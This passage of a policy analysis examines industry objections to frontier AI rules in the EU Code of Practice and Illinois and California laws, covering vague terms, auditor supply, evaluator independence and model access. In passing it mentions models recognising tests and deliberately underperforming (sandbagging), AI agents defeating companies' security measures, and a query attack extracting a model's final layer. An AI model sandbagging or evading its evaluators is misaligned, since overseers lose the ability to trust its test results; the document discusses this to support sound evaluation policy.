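But near misses matter elsewhere in the Code. A signatory must consider them when it identifies risks, and a near miss may be a reason to update the Model Report, which then goes to the AI Office. Companies therefore have to track them. The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It is unclear whether this includes a model refusing to help someone plan a poisoning. If it does, a popular chatbot could have thousands of near misses a day. Microsoft was right that the scope was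 unclear, and the definition has not fully clarified it.

| Provision of the final Code | What it controls | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | Means | Binding, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Encrypt stored model parameters to at least 256-bit security | Means | The company may use another measure that achieves the same objective |
| Have outsiders test the model | Means | Binding unless an exemption applies |
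| Give evaluators 20 business days | Means | An example; adequate time is binding |
| Use evaluators with a PhD | Means | Indicative |
| Include near misses in an incident report | Means | An example of a relevant pattern |
| Make safeguards sufficiently robust against attack | Outcome | Binding, but without a figure |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | Planning | Binding, but the company chooses the criteria |

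The most prescriptive parts of the safety chapter are the incident deadlines and the security appendix, which names a technical standard for network logins. De Champris, however, gave the external evaluation clause as his example of over-prescription. That clause is prescriptive about who does the testing but leaves the choice of tests largely open.

### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The main vagueness complaint in the EU concerns harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. The Disruptive Competition Project argued that the risk was worded too broadly to assess in a model, unless the Code tied it to manipulation made possible by the model's most advanced capabilities. Microsoft added that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model, and that Article 5 of the AI Act already bans manipulative AI systems. It proposed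 moving the risk to a list of factors that companies would be encouraged to consider.

The drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list. The final definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether it targets the general public or a few powerful people. It includes significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, which partly meets CCIA's request for a link to capabilities. But it does not set a boundary between persuasion and distortion. The definition of biological and chemical risk also contains the word "significantly", but people are more likely to disagree about whether an election campaign was manipulative than about whether a nerve gas attack took place.

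Researchers can measure part of this risk by testing models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about political issues with almost 77,000 people and measured how far people changed their views. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, so persuasiveness depends partly on the model and not only on the product built around it. But prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive, and whoever builds the product usually writes the prompt, which supports Microsoft's point. The experiments also measured persuasion, which is not always harmful.

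The definition matters in practice because the Code requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers for all four compulsory risks, including the one that is hardest to define. Neither objector raised this point. Signatories must base these tiers on the model's capabilities, but for other risks they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They may still express their overall estimate of a compulsory risk in words such as "moderate", which softens the requirement.

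### The terms that NetChoice attacked in Illinois

In its testimony of 26 May 2026, NetChoice criticized three terms in Senate Bill 315. It asked whether "unreasonable catastrophic risk" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe or a 0.01% chance. It also asked whether "meaningful human oversight" required a person to review every decision or every tenth one. It objected that "severe emotional distress", part of a definition of child safety risk, varies from child to child.

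Two of these terms come from a different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (House Bill 4705). It would have banned developers from using or deploying a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it contained the definition of child safety risk. Lawmakers and industry experts testified on the bill in early May, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026).

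Senate Bill 315 began as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and a Senate amendment later replaced its whole text. Neither that amendment, dated 11 May, nor the version the Senate passed on 21 May, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, contains a ban on unreasonable risk. NetChoice testified five days after the Senate passed the bill and may have reused arguments it had prepared against the House bill. Its veto request of 2 June repeats the objections to the audit but omits the passage on vague definitions.

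NetChoice overstated the point about children even as an objection to House Bill 4705. It claimed that almost any conversation that upset a child could create liability. The bill covered only behaviour that would count as intentional or reckless in a human, and "severe emotional distress" is an established legal term. In *McGrath v. Fahey* (1988), the Illinois Supreme Court required distress so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it.

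The law that the Illinois General Assembly enacted still contains the phrase about human oversight as part of its definition of catastrophic risk, but the phrase does not impose a duty of oversight. Under one branch of the definition, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same words.

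If a model carries out a cyberattack while one employee glances at a dashboard every hour, it is unclear whether that counts as meaningful oversight. If it does, the attack falls outside this branch of the definition, though it may fall under another, which covers models that evade control. The uncertainty matters because the definition affects what a developer must plan for and which incidents it must report within 72 hours. But a cautious developer can avoid the problem by treating doubtful cases as covered. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises developers to find possible auditors and build an incident-reporting process, among other steps, none of which depends on settling what "meaningful" means.

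A constitutional challenge for vagueness would probably fail. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned an Illinois village's rules for shops selling drug paraphernalia, the US Supreme Court applied a more lenient test to economic regulation, partly because businesses can be expected to study the law before they act. Large frontier developers can afford to do so. But NetChoice's complaint was about policy, and a law can be constitutional and still badly drafted.

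### Whether the two complaints contradict each other

The two complaints are compatible because a code can be too detailed in one clause, such as on the make-up of testing teams, and too vague in another, such as on manipulation. Both complaints can also apply to the same clause. For example, Microsoft objected that the duty covering near misses was an extra burden and that its extent was unclear.

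The two complaints call for conflicting remedies, because making a clause clearer usually means making it longer. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May required auditors only to work "consistent with best practices". Eight days later, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) added auditing standards, a test of competence, and rules on conflicts of interest and fees. It also expanded the required contents of the auditor's report from four items to seven. NetChoice still complained that the audit had no defined methodology, and now also objected that the "generally accepted auditing standards" the amendment referred to do not exist for AI safety.

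The same rewrite made the clause vaguer in ways that help developers. The first version would have required the auditor to report any instance of noncompliance it identified. The second, which became law, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe only "material deviations". An auditor can therefore leave out the fact that a developer published a document a day late. The enacted law also excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was "reasonable under the circumstances", and NetChoice did not ask how that could be measured.

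An association could ask for fewer duties, each precisely defined, without contradicting itself. Microsoft's paper comes close to this, but it usually proposes deleting an unclear duty or making it optional. NetChoice wanted the legislature to remove the audit, or at least delay it until someone had shown it was workable. These proposals would reduce uncertainty by reducing regulation, so their merit depends on whether the duties are worth having.

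### Rewriting "unreasonable risk" as a number

NetChoice's question about 0.1% and 0.01% deserves an answer, even though the enacted law does not raise it. The ban in House Bill 4705 could have read:

> A large frontier developer shall not deploy a frontier model if the probability that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident within 12 months of release exceeds 1 in 5,000.

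The figure has a precedent in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), where the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. That threshold is 0.02% per year, which is between NetChoice's two numbers.

A number makes the policy choice visible. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and every model carries exactly the permitted risk, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is then:

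| Limit for each model | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 26% |
| 0.02% | About 6% |
| 0.01% | About 3% |

A limit of 0.1% sounds strict, but few voters would accept a one-in-four chance per decade. The word "unreasonable" leaves the acceptable level of risk unstated. A number would make it explicit, let developers plan, and hold them all to the same limit.

But nobody could check compliance by observation. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent releases without a catastrophe, or 500 years at 30 releases a year. Engineers at a chemical plant can estimate risk from the failure records of valves and pumps, but AI developers have no comparable records. The probability would have to come from expert judgement, and two honest teams' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

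To make the clause enforceable, the legislature would have to specify who makes the estimate, by what method and with what allowance for uncertainty. It would also have to decide whether to count harm that a competitor's model would have made possible anyway. Each addition would invite the complaint that the law is too prescriptive.

The number would also leave out some of what "unreasonable" can cover. A developer whose model had a risk of 1 in 6,000 could ignore a cheap safeguard that would halve it. An incident with 51 deaths would count the same as a pandemic, and a model that sped up cancer research would face the same limit as one that wrote advertisements. A court applying the word "unreasonable" could consider all of this. British safety law deals with the first problem by combining the two approaches, so an operator whose risks are below the intolerable level must still reduce them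 as far as is reasonably practicable.

Lawmakers could instead set a limit on something an outside evaluator could measure, such as how well novices perform the steps of making a pathogen with a model's help. But the limit would cover only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and they would have to revise it often. The Code takes a middle course by requiring measurable tiers but letting each company set them.

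### Whether an auditor can assess an undefined term

NetChoice argued that an auditor cannot determine whether a company has met a "no unreasonable risk" standard when the law does not define "unreasonable", and that the audit would therefore become "theater".

Courts can apply a vague standard more easily than an auditor can. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which has no numerical definition, and courts apply it every day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. An auditor lacks a court's authority to decide what "reasonable" means. Courts can also draw on thousands of earlier cases about cars and barges, but there are none about the reasonable level of catastrophic risk from an AI model.

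Financial audit is a closer comparison. Under the UK Companies Act 2006, auditors state whether a company's accounts give a "true and fair view", which the Act does not define. Auditors can apply the term because accounting standards supply most of its meaning. The undefined term is still useful because it lets auditors object to accounts that follow every rule and still mislead. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a US appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants, even though expert witnesses had testified that the accounts met generally accepted accounting principles.

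NetChoice could also have cited the auditing profession's own rules. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than past financial results, practitioners may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. This means, among other things, that different practitioners using the criteria in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. A ban on unreasonable catastrophic risk with no further detail would probably fail that test today. An auditor could still check whether a company had considered the evidence and recorded its reasons, but that would be a narrower opinion than one on whether the risk was reasonable.

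The enacted Illinois law largely avoids the problem because it is mainly management-based. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, which might promise, for example, that two outside teams will test every new model for biological risk. Outside evaluators under the Code also avoid the problem, because the signatory decides how much risk is acceptable.

The Illinois law lets companies decide how vague the audit criteria will be. A developer risks a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "two outside teams" with "external input where appropriate". The law requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but sets no standard for how specific the description must be. An auditor could report that a framework has no thresholds, but would find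 it much harder to object to thresholds so loose that no model could cross them.

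## Whether there are enough qualified evaluators and agreed standards

NetChoice's main argument in Illinois was that an audit clause, however carefully worded, achieves nothing if nobody can do the audit. It told the House committee that Senate Bill 315 required developers to buy a service that did not exist, because nobody had written recognised standards for auditing frontier AI safety, certified any auditors or established a method. A developer that bought no audit would still face penalties, rising to $3 million for a repeated violation.

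NetChoice objected that the bill gave nobody the job of writing the standards or certifying the auditors. If nobody does that job before the audit duty begins in January 2028, a developer could break the law despite doing everything it can to comply. NetChoice accepted that competent auditors could eventually emerge, and said it was not just asking for more time.

### The earlier dispute in California

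Trade associations had made the same argument in California a year earlier, against bills that were not about frontier models. Assembly Bill 1018 would require outside audits of automated decision systems, such as software that screens job or loan applications. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025), writing for a coalition that included TechNet, called the third-party AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". It predicted a windfall for "a handful of companies" and argued that a five-year delay would only postpone the problem. As of July 2026, the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill.

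Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct, but did not require any audits. The Business Software Alliance (2025), or BSA, opposed the bill, treating it as a companion to AB 1018. BSA argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources, and that there was no guarantee it would have them by 2027. Yet the bill's register and conduct rules would have supplied part of the framework that BSA said was missing.

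These letters are weak evidence about frontier models. Checking whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men takes different skills from finding out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. AB 1018 also covered developers in every industry. A handful of auditors could not have served them all, but might be enough for the dozen or so companies that build frontier models.

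The associations combine three shortages in one objection: too few people able to evaluate models, no agreed methods, and no body that certifies evaluators. The evidence and the remedy differ for each.

### People who can test models

The AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These numbers are a rough guide to the size of the field. Some of the 20 may never have tested a model, because the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) offered places to organisations with experience of testing general-purpose AI models or a record of writing about AI governance. The number selected also partly reflects how selective the AI Office was, since the Commission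 counted more than 70 organisations at a broader workshop in December 2024.

Whether 20 is enough depends on demand. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected the duty to apply to 5 to 15 providers. Suppose there are ten, and each releases two models a year that do not qualify for an exemption. They would need 20 evaluations a year for each of the four compulsory risks. If only five organisations could test for biological risk, each would do four evaluations a year. At 20 business days per evaluation, the minimum the Code suggests, this would occupy one team at each organisation for about a third of the year. On these assumptions the evaluators could cope, unless several companies released models in the same month or the tests took much longer than the minimum.

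Illinois will need even fewer audits, one a year for each large frontier developer. These audits also require a different mix of people, since much of the work is checking documents and internal controls. The Act lets an audit firm contract with technical experts rather than employ them, so a large accounting firm could enter the market without first building a laboratory. EY, one such firm, is a member of BSA.

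Some of the companies that would have to buy these services have already promised to use them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NetChoice represents one of these companies, Meta. A voluntary pledge is easier to meet than a legal duty, because the company decides who counts as independent and how much to show them. But the pledge would make little sense if there were no independent evaluators.

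### Funding and independence

A shortage of money may limit the supply of evaluators more than a shortage of skill. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, including METR and Transluce, nonprofits that study advanced models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of the members' funding to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Grants make an evaluator less dependent on fees from the companies it tests, but more dependent on donors, who may own shares in those companies.

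Fees are a problem because evaluators have so few customers that they would depend heavily on each one. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when an audit firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row. An evaluator that earned all its fees in equal shares from six developers would get almost 17% from each, so every client would be above that threshold.

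Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters quoted the remark in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Many of the people with the right skills have also worked for the companies. Bak-Coleman points out that the chief executive of Guidelight, another member of the Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Excluding everyone who had worked for the companies would make evaluators more independent but leave fewer of them. California's new law on auditors is more moderate. It bars an audit firm from assigning someone to an audit if that person was materially responsible for the audit's subject matter at the company within the previous 12 months.

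At least for frontier models, the associations are wrong to say that the evaluation field barely exists. But a regulator that insists on strict independence could cause a shortage of qualified evaluators.

### Methods for audits and for tests

NetChoice argued that the Illinois bill contained no standards for what an audit should assess. This is an overstatement, because the auditor can compare the developer's conduct with the Act and with the developer's own framework. US accountants already have a professional standard, AT-C 315, for reporting on whether an organisation has complied with specified laws. It is general, but it covers planning, evidence and the form of the opinion.

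BSA itself pointed out in its 2025 letter that there are also standards specifically for AI, more than 20 of them published by a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. One, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how a company should manage its AI systems. Another, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited audit firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001.

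That certificate shows that a frontier developer can find an auditor and pass an audit. It provides little information about catastrophic risk, because a company can run an orderly management system and still misjudge how dangerous its model is. An ordinary auditor can check whether a developer hired the outside testers it promised in its framework. But if the developer promised that its safeguards would withstand expert attack, the auditor needs someone who can judge the attacks, and no auditing standard explains how to judge them.

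NetChoice's objection is therefore stronger for the technical part of the audit than for the rest. The same gap affects external evaluation under the Code, which is entirely technical.

Governments have begun to agree on how to run and report tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has published guidance that builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US government document on evaluation practice, and adds recommendations for third-party evaluators. The AISI guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It also recommends that reports describe each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) mentions AILuminate, a standardized benchmark that tests models across twelve categories of hazard.

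Two evaluators who follow such guidance should get results that a regulator can compare, but it is much less certain that those results predict what a model will do in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much about a model beyond the specific settings in which researchers test it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the variation in results "a mess" and said that tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

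But this is a weakness of testing in general, since a developer's own staff use the same methods, often on the same model in the same month. The California Chamber of Commerce told senators that developers were "fully competent" to assess their own systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody knows how to audit AI systems.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) discussed *independent evaluations* in its 2024 report on AI accountability. It found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones, but still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

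### Who decides which evaluators are qualified

The lack of certification is the clearest of the three gaps. No official body yet certifies evaluators of frontier models, and supporters of regulation agree that this is a problem. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told California legislators in a letter that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

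At the workshop in July, the AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators on criteria for qualification and independence. An evaluator should have expertise in the field of the risk, such as virology, and the skills to evaluate a model for systemic risk. The provider should have no influence over the evaluator's management, finances or operations. According to the European Commission's report on the workshop, published on 21 October 2026, the proposal was well received, though some participants raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

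The AI Office describes its views as provisional. Its report appeared 15 months after the Code and more than two months after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Until then, signatories were committed to using qualified independent evaluators without knowing how the regulator would judge qualification or independence. The Code's own definition gave them some guidance, but industry could fairly complain that the commitment and the enforcement powers came before the regulator's views.

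A scoring system would also affect the Code's exemption for signatories that search for an evaluator but fail to appoint one. If the AI Office publishes good scores for several organisations that can test for cyberattack risk, a signatory will struggle to show that it could not find one. If the Office scores strictly and few organisations pass, more signatories will qualify for the exemption. Strict scoring could therefore improve the quality of external evaluations but reduce their number.

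The AI Office's next workshop, in January 2027, is about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 asks whether public tiers of qualification would be useful and who should grade the evaluators. It also asks how to credit work done under a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements may prevent some of the most experienced evaluators from showing a regulator what they have done.

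Evaluators have written rules for themselves in the meantime. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that a frontier AI company should not own or govern its embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie the evaluator's pay to its findings. The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1.

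Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so a company could offer an evaluator a well-paid position during the evaluation. The standard also cannot address evaluators' fear of losing access next time. Although Bak-Coleman objects that evaluators are too close to industry, his criticism supports the trade associations' view that the field cannot yet certify itself.

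### Whether a legal duty would create the supply

Supporters of mandatory evaluation reply that the market is small because nobody is required to buy evaluations. Soder and Oueslati (2025) made this argument for the European think tank interface in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, while the Code was still in draft. A new evaluation firm has to hire scarce specialists before it has customers. If the Code requires external assessment by default, the firm can expect customers and its investors a return. As more firms enter, prices fall, which helps smaller developers most because they cannot afford to employ experts in every field of risk.

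To supplement the market, Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to support new ones with grants and competitions and build up their own testing institutes. They also proposed exempting companies that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code has a similar exemption.

The exemption is a good answer to NetChoice's central fear, that a company could be penalized because no market for evaluators had developed. Illinois could add a similar exemption to its Act. The exemption's weakness is that the company runs the search for an evaluator. A developer could offer low fees or an impossible schedule, receive no acceptable applications and test its model alone, so somebody has to check the terms it offered.

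There is little evidence yet on whether the Code has increased the supply of evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but NPR links this to a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved improperly, not to any legal duty. Soder and Oueslati point out that the EU required very large online platforms to undergo yearly outside audits when few firms had experience conducting them. Firms did take on the work, though this does not prove that they did it well.

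The opponents' best response is that a legal duty creates demand for reports, but a company can meet that duty with a bad report. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and would like a quick and favourable answer. An inexperienced firm that offers one may win business from a careful competitor. The public may then be worse off than with no audit, because it will trust the result.

This is an argument for quality control as much as for delay. According to CalMatters, a panel of experts that advised California's governor in November 2026 recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to please the companies they audit. But assignment would not increase the number of competent auditors, and a state agency would need enough expertise to choose well.

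Delaying a requirement helps only if someone uses the time to prepare for it. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the duty, but gave no state body the job of preparing. The coalition that opposed AB 1018 rejected even a five-year delay, so a longer wait would probably not have satisfied the associations. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed in June 2026 that developers be required to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. It also wanted government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer. Anthropic can afford evaluators and already works with them, so six months may be too short for its smaller rivals.

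### California's law on verifiers

California has taken on part of the work that NetChoice said nobody was doing. Its legislators had earlier tried to require audits directly. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, much as Illinois now does, but the legislature removed that clause. It also dropped audit clauses from a bill on chatbots and another on health care. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework setting out who may conduct audits and what standards they should use.

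The committee based this conclusion on a letter against AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA. The associations wrote that auditors should be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct, owe a duty of confidentiality and follow clear standards. The committee may have relied too heavily on this statement, because the Chamber had also objected to the cost of audits and the risk to intellectual property, and a framework for auditors would not remove those objections.

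California's SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to provide the framework for external evaluation. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state approves as competent to judge AI risks. The bill changed a great deal in the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the verifiers | Who sets the standards | What a company gains from verification |
|---|---|---|---|
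| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Each verifier, in its own plan | A defence against claims for injury or damage |
| July 2026 | A state agency | A new state commission | A court may take the audit into account |
| As signed, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | No new state standards; verifiers propose their methods | A court may take the audit into account |

Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, hoped to become a verifier. It estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the necessary expertise, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom had a commercial interest in the bill but also in having few competitors, so its estimate is weak evidence that qualified evaluators are scarce.

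Under the July version, a commission would have written the standards that the associations said were missing. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every industry. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they fit together. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years. Under SB 813, an auditor can also apply for approval as a verifier by showing expertise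 in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires companies to be audited.

Registration mostly requires filing information and following rules of conduct, so a customer learns little from it about an auditor's skill. Approval as a verifier should be better evidence of skill, depending on the criteria. Newsom brought work on the criteria forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security measures. The agency must now publish the criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the Illinois duty begins. Illinois developers could then choose an auditor that California has approved, although their own state's law does not mention the scheme.

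The November recommendations went further by calling for licensed verifiers to turn mandatory state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

### Whether BSA leaves any starting point

The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August, the day after the bill was amended. It welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards, but called a system for approving verifiers "premature" because California had no general requirement for private companies to have audits and had not decided which uses of AI needed them.

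A year earlier, BSA had opposed compulsory audits because the auditing profession was immature. Together, the two letters seem to imply that the state should not require audits until there is a profession to do them, and should not organise the profession until it requires audits, so legislators who followed both literally could do neither.

BSA proposes that legislators first decide which risks need outside verification. International bodies such as ISO would develop the standards, and recognised accreditation bodies would approve the auditors, without a separate scheme in each state. Meanwhile, companies would run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their high-risk systems. Under this plan, work on standards can go on before any law requires an audit.

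BSA also rightly criticised SB 813 for not requiring verifiers to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts may trust an organisation because the state has approved it, so careless approval could do more harm than no approval. The agency can still include such requirements in its criteria, but it does not have to.

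Seven weeks before BSA wrote, however, Illinois had already decided that frontier models needed external evaluation. OpenAI, a BSA member, publicly supported the Illinois bill. BSA's description of California was accurate when it wrote, but Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that on 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. That is far from a general audit requirement, but it gives the state a reason to care who the auditors are.

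International standards are also slow to develop. A committee is more likely to write a standard for auditing catastrophic risk if companies must soon buy such audits, because experts need to know how a standard will be used. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards as far as practicable, so California's scheme could adopt international standards as they appear. BSA wanted alignment to be compulsory, and legislators could have agreed to that without giving up the register. BSA did not say how to judge when auditing had become mature enough.

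## Whether outside access endangers trade secrets and security

Trade associations argue that giving outside evaluators access to a model puts the company's trade secrets at risk and makes a dangerous model easier to steal. They have made this argument mostly against the European Commission's rules for its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act, which allow deeper access than the Code requires. The argument is much stronger for some kinds of access than for others.

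### What evaluators can see at each level

With the most basic access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its answers, usually through the same kind of application programming interface (API) that paying customers use. The evaluator learns what a customer could get the model to do and whether clever prompts can defeat its safeguards. Once a model is on sale, this access exposes almost nothing that customers cannot already see, but it is not completely safe. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on API queries to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models.

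Evaluators also ask for a version of the model without safeguards, since refusals can hide what a model can do. This access mainly endangers the public, because someone who hacked the evaluator's account could get answers to dangerous questions. But the model stays on the company's servers, so the company can close the account as soon as it notices the breach.

Deeper access covers the model's internal signals, such as its written reasoning and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Evaluators want these signals because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluation group METR warned in 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Internal signals are also more valuable to a competitor than ordinary answers, because a rival could train its own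 model on a large collection of reasoning, and activations can reveal details of a model's design.

The deepest access is to the weights (the parameters that training produces) and the source code. With a copy of the weights, an evaluator can retrain the model to find out what a thief could turn it into, and can run experiments that the developer never sees. But anyone who steals that copy can use the model indefinitely, because the developer can't switch it off. Training code contains methods that a rival could use for its next model. The code that runs the model for customers shows whether customers get the same safeguards as the evaluators did.

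None of this matters much for models that companies publish for download, since anyone can already obtain the weights.

External evaluators rarely get the deeper kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often receive limited access, limited information and little time, and criticised the Code for asking for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The Code's examples of access go as far as internal activations and written reasoning. BSA (2026) itself pointed out that the Code does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights. The most serious security objection therefore applies to the Commission's powers, but hardly at all to external evaluation under the Code.

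### The Commission's draft and the replies to it

The Commission published its draft rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Its list of what access could cover, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), included source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called this access unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". The association wanted the Commission to prefer API access and treat access to a model as a last resort. It cited Article 92 and Article 78(2), which limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary.

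The EU AI Act only partly supports the demand that evaluation be a last resort. The Commission must find a provider's documents insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance, but it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition. CCIA Europe mentioned both situations, but its conclusion fits only compliance checks.

It also quoted Article 92(3) as allowing access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", but left out the next words, "including source code". BSA quoted the whole phrase but asked the Commission to remove the mention of source code from its draft, arguing that access to source code had no added value. Removing it would have changed little, because the Act would still have allowed the Commission to request that access.

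The associations had a better case against access to weights and employee-level access, because Article 92 mentions neither. BSA complained that the draft contained no test linking the depth of access to the purpose of the evaluation. Actuaries, who have less to lose from such access, raised a similar concern. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) supported the evaluations, since actuaries rely on these models in insurance and pensions, but suggested limiting access to what is necessary and proportionate.

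BSA raised three further points about access:

- The draft let evaluators "modify" the state of a system, which might allow them to alter a model while customers were using it. Evaluators do have a use for this power. They might suppress the activations linked to recognising a test, for example, and see whether the model behaves worse. They can do so on a separate copy.
- A provider may have no right to let the Commission into a cloud company's servers, and may not even know who is running a model that it has released for download.
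- If the EU can demand weights, governments with weaker security or less respect for the law may demand them too. This is plausible, but such governments can make the demand without a European precedent.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) took the opposing view in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He welcomed the draft's long list of types of access because it would make evaluations more rigorous and reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may request. He also wanted the rules to state that the Commission can test a model with and without its safeguards.

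His main evidence that evaluators need access to weights and infrastructure was METR's warning about o3. He concluded from it that an evaluator could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. This is a good argument for access to internal signals, but a company can share a model's reasoning without handing over its weights. Access to weights has to be justified by experiments that require retraining the model, or by distrust of the developer. A regulator that suspects a company of misleading it has more reason for distrust than an evaluator the company hired.

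### What changed in the final rules

The European Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | CCIA Europe's request | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Open-ended list, including employee-level access | API access preferred; model access only as a last resort | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives; list still open-ended |
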